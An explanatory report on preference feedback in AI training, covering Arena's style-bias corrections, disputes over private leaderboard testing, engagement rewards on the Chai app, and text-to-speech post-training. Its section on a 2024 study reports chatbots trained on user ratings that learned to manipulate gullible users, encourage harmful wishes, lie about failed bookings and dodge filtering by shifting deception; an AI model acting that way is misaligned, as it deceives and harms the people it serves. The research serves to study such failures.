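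Some of these preferences favour less accurate answers. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. The researchers proposed scoring accuracy separately from other qualities. This greatly improved a language model's judgements, particularly on accuracy, but did not significantly improve those of crowdworkers.

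*Reward Bias Substitution* describes two corrections for length bias that made reward models worse at predicting people's choices overall. The failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people had good reason to want a longer answer. The paper also argues that correcting one bias makes training push the model harder towards others. A chatbot that can no longer gain from extra length may start to add more bold text or agree with the user more often.

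### Correcting a ranking for style

Arena can correct its ranking without changing any model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran the site, adds differences in style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z_k$ is the difference between their answers on style feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight that voters seem to give that feature. The four features in the first version were length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Fitting the formula to the votes gives each model a strength that excludes the estimated effect of its style.

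LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two values, so 20 extra tokens count for more when the answers are short. The result is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. It then normalises these values to make the weights comparable. Length had a weight of 0.249, far above lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019). If one unit is a standard deviation, a typical difference in length gives the longer of two otherwise equal answers a 56% chance of winning. A typical difference in the number of lists gives the answer with more lists a 51% chance.

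Those small advantages were enough to rearrange the ranking of August 2024. Models with similar scores can share a rank.

| Model | Original rank | Corrected for length | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Correcting for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus further than correcting for length alone, although length had the larger weight. This may be because long answers usually contain more formatting. Without length in the formula, the weight of lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, so the formatting weights probably included some of the effect of length.

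Correcting the ranking for length may take away some of the credit a model deserves for useful detail. An answer that works through a problem step by step is longer and may also be better, and the formula can't separate the effects of length and quality on its success. LMSYS acknowledged this and hoped to run randomised trials.

With this correction, the experimental Llama 4 fell from second to fifth. That is still far above the released version's 32nd place, so length and formatting probably explain only part of the difference. Arena later extended the correction to emojis and tone, using a Gemini model to sort answers into five categories from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. When Arena corrected for emojis and tone as well as length and formatting, the experimental Llama 4 and xAI's Grok 3 dropped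 in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

Voters favoured very negative answers as well as cheerful ones. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. Other sites have adopted similar corrections. The ranking in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), for example, adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

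### Private tests and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Meta had tested many other versions on Arena before the launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 unreleased Meta models on the main ranking in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site.

A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score gains from luck, even if all the versions are equally good. If it enters 27 identical models, each with a margin of error of about 20 points either way, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

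Arena responded that the margins of error for the two copies overlapped, so there was no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but it does not answer the objection that a company can keep the lucky score and discard the other.

The two sides also disagreed about how much a company can gain. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation, but their paper gives inconsistent results. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another reports about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that the size of the effect depended on how much the simulated scores varied, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

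Arena is right that new votes remove the effect of luck, but companies still gain an advantage by finding a version that voters really prefer. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, they scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between and margins of error that barely overlapped. Arena thinks it is good if testing helps companies find their best models, but "best" here means most popular with Arena's voters, and Meta released a different version of Llama 4 from the one those voters liked.

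Arena also denied giving large companies special treatment. It wrote that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many as its capacity allowed. It planned to state this more clearly. If a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, Arena also planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected another 2,000 votes. Singh and colleagues wanted a firm limit on private versions and permanent publication of every score.

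Companies also receive data from these contests. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%. To see how useful the data is, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three different mixtures of examples. They tested each resulting model on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and had GPT-4o choose between that model's answers and those of Llama 3.1 8B.

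| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting, since the model improved on Arena's prompts but not on MMLU. Arena objected that no people voted in this test, so it does not show that the model would climb the real ranking. MMLU is also a weak comparison because its questions are multiple-choice, and a model can become much better at open-ended requests without learning new facts. The experiment shows that Arena's data helps a model do well on Arena's kind of prompt, but it does not show that the improvement is superficial.

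### The Chai experiment

Arena's voters compare two answers. A company that runs a companion app has a commercial reason to care about what users do after each reply, and can record it without asking them. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used such records to improve the chatbots on Chai, an app where people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures.

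The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which the team had fine-tuned on novels and other literature because ordinary conversation data made it bland. For the reward model, they trained small versions of GPT-2 to predict how users would react to a reply. They used three kinds of signal:

- whether the user kept talking, which they tested with different numbers of further messages
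- whether the user pressed the button to regenerate the reply
- how many stars out of four the user gave the reply, which the app asked for about 5% of the time

None of these signals requires a paid rater. The team had 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot reply.

The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and the reward model picked the one to send. Irvine and colleagues did not use the reward model to change the chatbot, whereas Meta fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on answers chosen this way. The experiment therefore tests the reward but not reinforcement learning, which could have pushed the replies much further in the same direction.

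The team tested the reward models on the live app by randomly assigning users to the chatbot with or without a reward model and measuring the average number of messages they sent per session. These tests usually lasted 12 hours, but longer ones followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days. The table shows the results of a 30-day test as percentage changes from the chatbot without a reward model.

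| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies regenerated | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users had returned on day 30 without a reward model, an increase of 30.3% would bring the figure to 13%. The paper's abstract mentions a gain of up to 70% in conversation length, but the largest gain in the paper's results is 54%. Part of that gain came from switching to a different version of GPT-J, which lengthened conversations by 16% without any reward model.

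Star ratings were less useful. Users gave the maximum four stars to 84.3% of the replies they rated, so a top rating provided little information. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error, while one that predicted ratings of three or more stars lengthened them by 9.8%. Irvine and colleagues concluded that avoiding bad replies mattered more than finding ones that users would rate as perfect.

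### What engagement leaves out

The reward model that lengthened conversations most brought back the fewest users. A person may keep talking because the chatbot is interesting or because it has misunderstood and needs correcting. A reply that ends with a question invites another message whether or not the user has anything to add. Pressing the regenerate button usually means that the user disliked that reply, so it is a clearer sign than conversation length. This may be why avoiding replies that users would regenerate improved user retention more than it lengthened conversations.

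Whether users return after 30 days is a better measure of lasting interest, but it can't distinguish enjoyment from dependence. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were more willing to return to a chatbot that took their side in a quarrel, even though its responses left them less willing to make amends. Rewarding return visits could therefore encourage flattery. It could also penalise a companion that helped a lonely user make friends and rely on the app less.

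Irvine and colleagues did not report whether users slept less, felt better or neglected other people. Conversation length also depends on things other than what the chatbot writes. Adding a one-second delay to each reply shortened conversations by 3%.

### Learning to target susceptible users

Harm to a small group may not show up in average figures. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. These ratings were closer to ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons than to time spent on Chai, but both kinds of feedback come from the person the chatbot is talking to.

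They started with Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot with KTO, a method that uses single replies marked as good or bad and does not need pairs. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving, in four settings:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
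|---|---|---|
| Talking about personal problems | Support for harmful wishes, such as taking drugs | To encourage them |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To lie about the booking or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after doing it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

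Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. Larger models, including a 27-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family, also learned it.

Few real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the first setting with only some of the users susceptible. These users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users rated sensible advice more highly. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else good advice. It did this even without being told that these users were gullible.

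This happens because, if one group rewards encouragement and the other rewards good advice, a chatbot that can tell them apart gets the most reward by treating them differently. Nearly everyone gets good advice, so ordinary checks can miss the problem. A developer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no susceptible users. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which do not include such users, showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

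The remedies worked only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting it changed the form of the deception. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage users from making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

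Williams and colleagues built these settings to produce bad behaviour, and describe the harmful-advice setting as unrealistic. The simulated users' reactions are only a guess at what real people would do. Conversations lasted one or two turns, because training on longer ones was too unstable. The study is good evidence that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it cannot show how often it happens in real products.

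It also suggests that feedback within an app could fit a chatbot to particular kinds of user more closely than votes on Arena can. Arena's models have no background information about individual voters, so a developer can tune a chatbot only to the tastes of voters in general, which is probably why the experimental Llama 4 used emoticons. A companion app may hold a record of a user's history, moods and worries, and a chatbot trained on that user's reactions could learn which approach works on people like them.

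### Disclosure and allegation

Irvine and colleagues described rewarding a chatbot for engagement, and also planned to fine-tune the language model on users' latest conversations. Their paper dates from 2023, so it is weak evidence about how Chai trains its chatbots in 2026.

Meta's launch announcement for Llama 4 did not report any reward for keeping people talking, and neither Arena's operators nor LeCun accused the company of using one.

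The training rewards that OpenAI listed in May 2025, after the GPT-4o incident, did not include time spent or return visits. But OpenAI looks at patterns of use in its A/B tests, and if a company uses such data to help choose which version to release, a more engaging model has an advantage even when no training reward measures engagement. Chai's experiment applied the same kind of selection to single replies, and this was enough to make conversations longer.

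## Released text-to-speech systems: Qwen3-TTS and what its feedback consists of

Chatbot companies can learn what people like from votes, ratings and signs of engagement. Developers of text-to-speech systems depend far more on automatic measures, such as the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong. Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS, released in January 2026, is a partial exception because its developers used human feedback in the first of three post-training stages. Their technical report describes that stage in two sentences and has no results that isolate its effect.

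### Three stages of post-training

Qwen3-TTS can copy a voice from three seconds of audio, create one from a written description or speak in a preset voice. The Qwen team pretrained it on more than 5 million hours of speech in 10 languages, then continued with cleaner recordings and finally longer ones.

According to *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, post-training started with DPO. The team built preference pairs of speech samples "based on human feedback".

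The second stage used GSPO with "rule-based rewards" to improve the model's abilities and its stability across tasks. The team does not list the rules. Other developers reward a low error rate or a close match to the reference voice at this stage. Qwen may have done the same, but "rule-based" could also cover checks for long silences or repeated words.

In the third stage, the team lightly fine-tuned the model on particular speakers to create its preset voices. This stage uses imitation rather than feedback, though the team also credits it with making the speech more natural and expressive. In a rough comparison of published error rates, the 1.7-billion-parameter model with a preset voice called Aiden made fewer errors than the base model in four of the 10 languages and more in the other six. The largest rise was in Russian, from 3.2% to 4.7%. However, the stage may not have caused the increases,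 because the base model was copying other voices in its test and the team had tuned Aiden on only one language.

### What the Qwen team left out

The team does not say how many people gave feedback, how many pairs it used, which languages the listeners spoke or what they were listening for. These details matter more for speech than for text. Someone who knows no Korean can tell whether a Korean recording is noisy, but not whether the stress is right. The listeners may have chosen directly between recordings, but "human feedback" could also mean ratings or fault reports that the team later turned into pairs.

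The report also doesn't include a version without the DPO stage for comparison, and its tests would be poorly suited to comparing the two. They measure error rates and speaker similarity, neither of which shows whether people like the speech. For instructions about style, the team used a benchmark called InstructTTSEval, in which a language model judges whether the speech matches the instruction. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) identifies the original judge as a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the part of the benchmark where systems keep a given voice, a Gemini speech system had the highest score in every column of Qwen's results. Google's systems may be better, but these scores are weak evidence of that because the judge is from the same model family.

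The Qwen team writes that its larger model has "human-like quality" and has avoided "overfitting to ASR-related metrics" (scores from automatic speech recognition). Only listeners could confirm this, but the report includes no listening tests of the model's speech.

Even the error rates depend on who measures them. On a standard Chinese test, Qwen reports 0.77% for its 1.7-billion-parameter base model, a later study found 0.97% for the same model, and *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* lists 1.22%. For English, all three figures are 1.23% or 1.24%. A difference of a few tenths of a point between two systems' Chinese error rates therefore means little unless the same team tested both.

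### Voxtral TTS: automatic preference pairs

Mistral released Voxtral TTS in March 2026. *Voxtral TTS* (Liu, Tacnet et al., 2026) describes using DPO mainly to lower the error rate and improve speaker similarity. A Mistral language model was given random personas and generated replies to, or continuations of, what a speaker says in a reference recording. Voxtral then generated several readings of each text in that speaker's voice. The developers sorted the readings into winners and losers by error rate, speaker similarity, steadiness of volume, the predicted quality score UTMOS and language-model judgements, with no people involved in choosing the pairs.

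The developers published results from before and after this training. The table shows four of the nine languages. Lower error rates and higher UTMOS scores are better.

| Language | Error rate before DPO | Error rate after DPO | UTMOS before | UTMOS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 4.08% | 0.83% | 3.05 | 3.12 |
| French | 5.01% | 3.22% | 2.76 | 2.83 |
| English | 0.84% | 0.63% | 4.25 | 4.30 |
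| Hindi | 3.39% | 4.99% | 3.43 | 3.56 |

Hindi was the only language in which errors increased, yet it had the largest gain in predicted quality. Speaker similarity, one of the two main targets, changed by no more than 0.01 in any language. The developers also noticed that the model skipped fewer words and faded in volume less often.

Liu and colleagues stopped after one pass through the data, because longer training on synthetic speech made the voice more robotic. This resembles the over-optimisation in OpenAI's summariser, where scores kept rising while quality fell. But they don't report how the automatic scores changed with longer training, so the robotic voice could also have come from the model learning from its own imperfect recordings.

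Native speakers compared the finished Voxtral system with its competitors without knowing which was which. Setting ties aside, they preferred Voxtral to ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 in 68.4% of comparisons of cloned voices, but to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS in only 35% to 37% of comparisons of preset voices. These results measure the quality of the finished system, but they don't show whether DPO improved it for listeners, because the paper reports no listening test of the model before DPO.

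Mistral's own results give reason to doubt the measures it trained on. Liu and colleagues found that UTMOS correlates only weakly with people's preferences. ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 beat ElevenLabs v3 on most automatic measures, but v3 did better with listeners. When Mistral's developers strengthened a setting that ties the speech more closely to the reference voice, almost every automatic score improved, but listeners in internal tests found that the model no longer conveyed the emotion in the text.

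### Rewards for accuracy and likeness

JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, trained JoyAI-Voice 2.0 with reinforcement learning that rewarded only a low error rate and a close match to the reference voice. The developers weighted accuracy five times as heavily as similarity for the first few hundred steps, then reversed the ratio. The finished system had the lowest average error rate in their comparison, 2.51%. Its average speaker similarity was 0.748, well below the best system's 0.792, despite the heavy weight on similarity late in training. The paper gives no scores from before reinforcement learning, so the low error rate may be due more to the model's design or data.

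Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SwanVoice*, describe a system from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, for conversations between up to four speakers. Its accuracy reward compares individual sounds and tones instead of words, because many Chinese characters have more than one pronunciation. The full reward is

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{-\text{WER}} + s\right)$$

where WER is the error rate for sounds and $s$ is speaker similarity. A reading with every sound right and a similarity of 0.70 scores 0.85. One with 10% of the sounds wrong and a similarity of 0.82 scores 0.86, so training would favour the less accurate reading.

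SwanVoice was strongest in expressiveness, which this reward does not measure. In ratings by Gemini 3 Pro, it scored higher than all the open systems in the comparison, but its error rate for single-speaker recordings was 17%, against an average of 12% for the others. Li and colleagues had selected emotional recordings from podcasts, films and radio dramas, which probably explains more of the expressiveness than the final training stage does. They noticed that the speech also became more expressive after reinforcement learning, but regard this as a side effect.

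In *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe a newer Qwen system, from July 2026, whose automatic rewards cover sensible length, variety and well-timed pauses as well as accuracy and likeness. They found that pushing error rates lower consistently made speech less natural and expressive, so they settled for a balance. None of the rewards they list comes from listeners. Even so, the system ranked first on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, where people compare anonymous recordings, with an Elo score of 1,237 from 1,427 samples. Its margin of error overlapped with that of the runner-up, Simba 3.2. A system can apparently do very well with listeners without any reported training on their choices.

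### Why "RLHF" is a loose name

Voxtral TTS, JoyAI-Voice 2.0 and SwanVoice use the same family of training algorithms as RLHF, but they do not use people's comparisons of outputs. Calling their training RLHF would suggest that listeners had approved of the changes, when the training shows only that certain scores could rise.

Researchers still often group the methods together. In their review *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications*, Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2025) present DPO as one way of implementing RLHF. They screened about 500 papers and found 30 that applied preference learning to audio. Half of these were about analysing emotion, mostly in speech, and nine were about generating audio. Of the 11 systems they list that used modern training methods, only four had rewards based even partly on people's judgements. One of the others, SpeechAlign, makes its preference pairs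 by assuming that real speech is better than synthetic speech.

The field is small, and the count of 30 is only a rough measure of its size. The search terms included "audio", "music" and "acoustic" but not "speech", which may have excluded some relevant papers. On the other hand, Broukhim and colleagues counted systems trained by reinforcement learning on automatic scores, even if nobody had compared recordings. They ran the search in March 2025, before any of the systems in this section came out.

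Some automatic measures do reflect human judgement indirectly. UTMOS is a network trained on people's ratings of recordings, much as a reward model is trained on their choices. But those people were rating other systems, and the network can be badly wrong about a new one. In an Adobe experiment on emphasis, UTMOS gave Fish Audio S2, a commercial system, 4.20 for naturalness and Adobe's own model 3.55, whereas listeners gave them 2.90 and 3.47.

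### Using listeners where measures fail

*AuK Technical Report* (2026) gives a fuller account of human feedback. AuK is an open model that generates and edits speech. A user might ask it to make a recording sound happier or to remove a cough. According to the report, no existing measure could judge such varied edits, so the developers asked people to rate them. For each request, the model produced 10 or 20 versions, and annotators marked each as a failure, a partial success or a success. A group of ten with three failures, four partial successes and three successes yields 33 preference pairs. After dropping groups without useful differences, the developers had 818 groups containing 9,080 rated versions.

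For ordinary speech generation, they used automatic rewards because they reasoned that software can measure accuracy and speaker similarity reliably. A reading with wrong words earned no credit for speaker similarity, which prevents the trade-off between accuracy and similarity that SwanVoice's formula allows. This later stage also repaired some of the damage that training on edits had done to ordinary speech.

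Automatic feedback can still produce changes that people notice and want. In *EMPDPO*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an Adobe model to stress a chosen word, as in "She *called* today" to make clear that she didn't send a message. Software that detects emphasis picked the best and worst of five readings, giving 5,171 pairs for DPO. The developers then asked 364 native speakers of six languages to rate the results from 1 to 5. Ratings for emphasis rose from 3.15 before DPO to 3.56 after it, while those for naturalness barely changed, from 3.52 to 3.47.

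The Qwen report lacks this kind of comparison. The developers also continued supervised training for as many steps as DPO had taken, and the emphasis score did not change, so extra training alone does not explain the gain. They found one fault that the emphasis detector could not have revealed. With one choice of additional training data, the speech became 5.7 decibels louder and a measure of sound quality fell from 4.4 to 3.7, but the emphasis score was exactly the same as for the better version.

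### Retraining Qwen3-TTS to be more expressive

A voice-cloning system copies a speaker's delivery as well as their voice, so a flat reference recording tends to produce a flat reading of an exciting text. In *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech*, published in November 2026, researchers from Alibaba and Nanjing University, some of whom had worked on Qwen3-TTS, tried to make the model take the voice from the reference but the delivery from the text.

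Google's models supplied most of the feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the texts, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS read each text once, and Qwen3-TTS read each one ten times. The researchers proposed the Gemini reading as the preferred one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked whether it suited the text better. To cover more voices, they used software to convert the preferred readings into the voices of 500 speakers. They removed pairs that failed checks for accuracy, sound quality or speaker similarity.

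In the first stage, the researchers trained the model on these pairs with DPO. In the second, they used GSPO with automatic rewards and expressiveness scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the third, they gave a copy of the model an expressive reference recording and trained the model itself to predict the same speech tokens from a flatter recording.

| Measure | Original | After DPO | After GSPO | Final |
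|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, on the EmergentTTS-Eval benchmark | 18.5 | 66.8 | 69.6 | 81.2 |
| Vocal cues beyond the words, same benchmark | 38.4 | 57.6 | 66.3 | 73.9 |
| Expressiveness, rated by listeners | 3.40 | 3.70 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Prosody, rated by listeners | 3.45 | 3.80 | 3.90 | 3.95 |
| Naturalness, rated by listeners | 4.15 | 3.85 | 4.15 | 4.00 |
| Similarity to the reference voice, rated by listeners | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.95 | 3.80 |
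| English speaker similarity, automatic | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

Most of the gain in emotion came from DPO. The number of speakers may have mattered more than the amount of data. DPO had earlier reached 30.6 with 150,000 recordings and 30 speakers, but it reached 66.8 with 20,000 pairs and 500 speakers. The two datasets also differed in other ways, but five of six scores improved when the researchers went from 100 to 500 speakers and kept the number of pairs fixed.

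Supervised fine-tuning on the Gemini readings also made the model's speech more emotional but worsened its pronunciation of difficult words. In a test with one familiar voice, the pronunciation score fell from 65.3 to 53.3, whereas DPO raised it to 69.1.

The best evidence of real improvement comes from 20 listeners who directly compared the retrained model with the baseline when both copied the same flat recordings. They preferred the retrained model 67.4% of the time and the baseline 25.7%. The test covered only three voices, but no Gemini model was involved in the judging.

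However, the generated speech sounded less like the speaker it was meant to imitate. Automatic speaker similarity dropped by 0.13 in English and by 0.10 in Chinese, where the original model had scored 0.77. A more animated delivery could make the software's measurement less accurate, but listeners also heard less resemblance, so the researchers accept that some of the loss is real. The loss might not bother a company producing audiobooks, but it would matter more to someone who had cloned their own voice.

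### Was the benchmark's judge also the source of the reward?

Gemini 2.5 Pro may well have both rewarded the model and scored the benchmark. The study does not name the benchmark's judge, but it calls Gemini 2.5 Pro "the automated evaluator" when reporting that its choices agreed with people's on 80.1% of pairs. If Gemini did both, the rise from 18.5 to 81.2 would partly measure how well the model had learned to produce speech that Gemini rates highly.

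Some of the results would fit that explanation. The last stage raised the emotion score by 11.6 points, but listeners' ratings of expressiveness did not change and naturalness fell. For one familiar voice, the final model scored 91.3 for emotion, higher than the 88.2 of the Gemini speech system that had supplied its preferred examples. The final model may convey emotion better than the Gemini system or may just produce speech with features that score well.

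Another test shows how much the emotion score depended on Gemini's reward. For a familiar voice, DPO had raised the score from 65.2 to 89.8, and GSPO with all four rewards raised it to 92.3. When the researchers removed Gemini's reward and kept those for accuracy, sound quality and speaker similarity, the score ended at 62.9. If all these figures are for the same voice, training with the remaining rewards erased DPO's entire gain in emotion, even though speaker similarity and sound quality improved. Rewards based on speech recognition have also flattened the pitch of speech from other systems.

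Gemini's judgement therefore provided information that the usual automatic measures could not, and the listeners' comparisons suggest that it was broadly right. The size of the improvement is less certain, and the listeners' ratings are a safer guide to it than the benchmark.

### What voice companies disclose

Four commercial companies, Alibaba, Mistral, JD.com and ByteDance, have each published their training method in some detail. For the systems described here, only the Qwen3-TTS and AuK developers have reported training on human judgements of speech, and only the AuK developers gave the number of ratings.

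Chen and colleagues describe how Fish Audio, a company that specialises in synthetic voices, trained its S2 model. The company first used supervised fine-tuning to teach S2 to follow instructions placed within the text, such as a tag for emphasis. It then used GRPO, with a model that transcribes words and vocal cues and lowers the reward when the speech leaves out an instruction. This feedback is automatic, although Fish Audio may also have used listeners elsewhere in its training.

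ElevenLabs appears in several of these papers as a competitor. Researchers can pay to generate speech with its system and test the results, but they cannot tell from a recording whether listeners' choices were used to train the model.

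## A Korean call-centre voice: clearer words, flatter speech

In 2025 a team in Seoul tried both automatic scores and listeners' choices as guides for training the same text-to-speech voice, which avoids the many other differences between finished products. Rewards from a speech recogniser made the voice easier to transcribe, but listeners ranked that version last of the nine systems they compared. A version trained on people's choices ranked first, though its lead over the voice with no feedback training was small enough to be due to chance.

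Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*. Most of them worked at Channel Corporation, which sells customer-service software, including an AI agent that answers phone calls.

### One voice, two kinds of feedback

The team started with Llasa-1B, an open model that predicts speech tokens. They trained it on about 36,000 hours of public Korean recordings, then fine-tuned it on 18 hours of one woman's speech from conversations with customers. The resulting base model had a character error rate of 2.90% on 50 sentences from real customer calls, compared with 10.45% for the original Llasa-1B.

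For the automatic feedback, the team used GRPO on 1.6 million texts. A speech recogniser supplied two measures of each reading. One was the character error rate, $c$. The other, $\ell$, was the average negative log-likelihood, which is low when the recogniser gives the right text a high probability. The reward combines them:

$$U_c = 1 - \tanh(\tau_c c), \qquad U_\ell = e^{-\ell/\tau_\ell}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{0.6/U_c + 0.4/U_\ell}$$

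The two $\tau$ settings control how quickly the reward falls as each measure gets worse. If both are 3, a reading with no errors and $\ell = 0.3$ gets a reward of 0.96, while one with 10% errors and the same $\ell$ gets 0.78. The formula has no term for pitch, pauses or stress.

The team collected human feedback in three rounds. In each round, people chose between new readings by the latest model, and the team trained it on 200 of these preference pairs with DPO. Finally, 27 listeners compared pairs of anonymous recordings and cast 596 votes.

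| System | Character error rate | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.90% | 1150 |
| GRPO, recogniser reward | 2.20% | 754 |
| GRPO, with speaker similarity added | 42.63% | 879 |
| DPO, first round | 5.80% | 1097 |
| DPO, second round | 3.60% | 1190 |
| DPO, third round | 3.30% | 1064 |
| Supertone | 2.98% | 1047 |
| ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 | 4.74% | 955 |
| GPT-4o-mini-tts | 2.91% | 849 |

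### How much 596 votes can show

Training with the recogniser reward lowered the base model's Elo rating by 396 points. By the usual Elo formula, the base model should win 91% of its contests with the GRPO version. After the second round of human feedback, the model rated 40 points above the base model, which corresponds to winning 56% of their contests.

Nine systems make 36 pairings, so each pairing would get about 17 votes if the votes were spread evenly. In that case, the gap between any two systems has a margin of error of roughly 80 points either way, and more if some listeners' votes followed their personal tastes. The loss of 396 points far exceeds that margin, but the gain of 40 does not.

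The other two rounds scored 54 and 86 points below the base model, and the average of all three rounds, 1117, is also below it. When the same votes are used to pick the best of three versions and to measure its quality, luck raises its score somewhat, as happens when a company tests many versions on Arena. The scores also follow no trend that the team could have used to decide when to stop.

Shin and colleagues write that the first round's score "rises" to 1096.5, but it is a rise only relative to the GRPO version. The human rounds began from the base model, which had never lost its prosody, so the experiment doesn't show that preference pairs can repair a voice that has gone flat. The paper gives no pitch measurements for the DPO versions.

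The two kinds of training used different algorithms and amounts of data as well as different judges. Training with the recogniser used 1.6 million texts, while training on human judgements used 600 pairs. A fairer test would have included DPO on pairs chosen by the recogniser. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this recogniser reward damaged this voice, but weak evidence that human pairs improved it.

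The drop in errors is also small. If the 50 test sentences average 30 characters each, the drop from 2.90% to 2.20% is about 10 characters. But larger tests confirm that recogniser rewards reduce errors.

### Why the speech went flat

An error rate does not measure how lively a reading is, but that alone would not make speech flatter. Something in the reward must have favoured flat readings.

The likelihood term is a plausible cause. Once a model makes few mistakes, most readings of a sentence have no errors, and the likelihood determines which of them scores highest. Suppose two error-free readings have $\ell = 0.3$ and $\ell = 0.6$. Their rewards differ only slightly, at 0.96 and 0.92, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group, so in a group of two their advantages become +1 and −1. If steady, careful delivery slightly raises the recogniser's confidence in the words, training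 will repeatedly favour it. Shin and colleagues did not train on the error rate alone, which would have tested this explanation.

The researchers compared the pitch of the base and GRPO versions and reported less variation after GRPO. But their chart appears to standardise the pitch within each recording, which would hide any change in range and show only changes in the shape of the distribution. The listeners' votes are better evidence that something went wrong, although they recorded only which voice each listener preferred, not why.

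In *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the same reward formula, with the same 0.6 and 0.4 weights, to train CosyVoice 2. Ten native speakers of each of four languages, including Korean, rated the speech for naturalness, and the ratings rose significantly in all four. The English rating rose from 4.22 to 4.43 out of 5. With Llasa-1B, the model the Korean team had started from, the formula cut character errors in Chinese from 7.73% to 1.30% but did not significantly improve naturalness.

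Liu and colleagues used 4,000 sentences and a KL penalty. The Korean team used 400 times as many texts and mention no KL penalty in their description of the GRPO training. The models also differ. CosyVoice 2's tokens mainly represent the content of speech, and another network supplies much of the acoustic detail. Llasa's tokens determine the whole sound, so training on a reward can change the delivery more.

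Long training can make a model worse even with a KL penalty. In *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Alibaba trained CosyVoice 2 using recognition accuracy as the reward. With GRPO, the model outperformed the starting model for the first 1,000 steps, then deteriorated rapidly after about 1,500. This resembles the over-optimisation in OpenAI's summariser and suggests that Channel's recogniser reward might have done less harm if the team had stopped training earlier.

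### Speech that doesn't stop

To make the speech less monotone, Shin and colleagues added speaker similarity to the reward, with 20% of the weight. Similarity scores rose, but the model often failed to produce the token that ends a recording and kept going after reading the text. The character error rate reached 42.63%.

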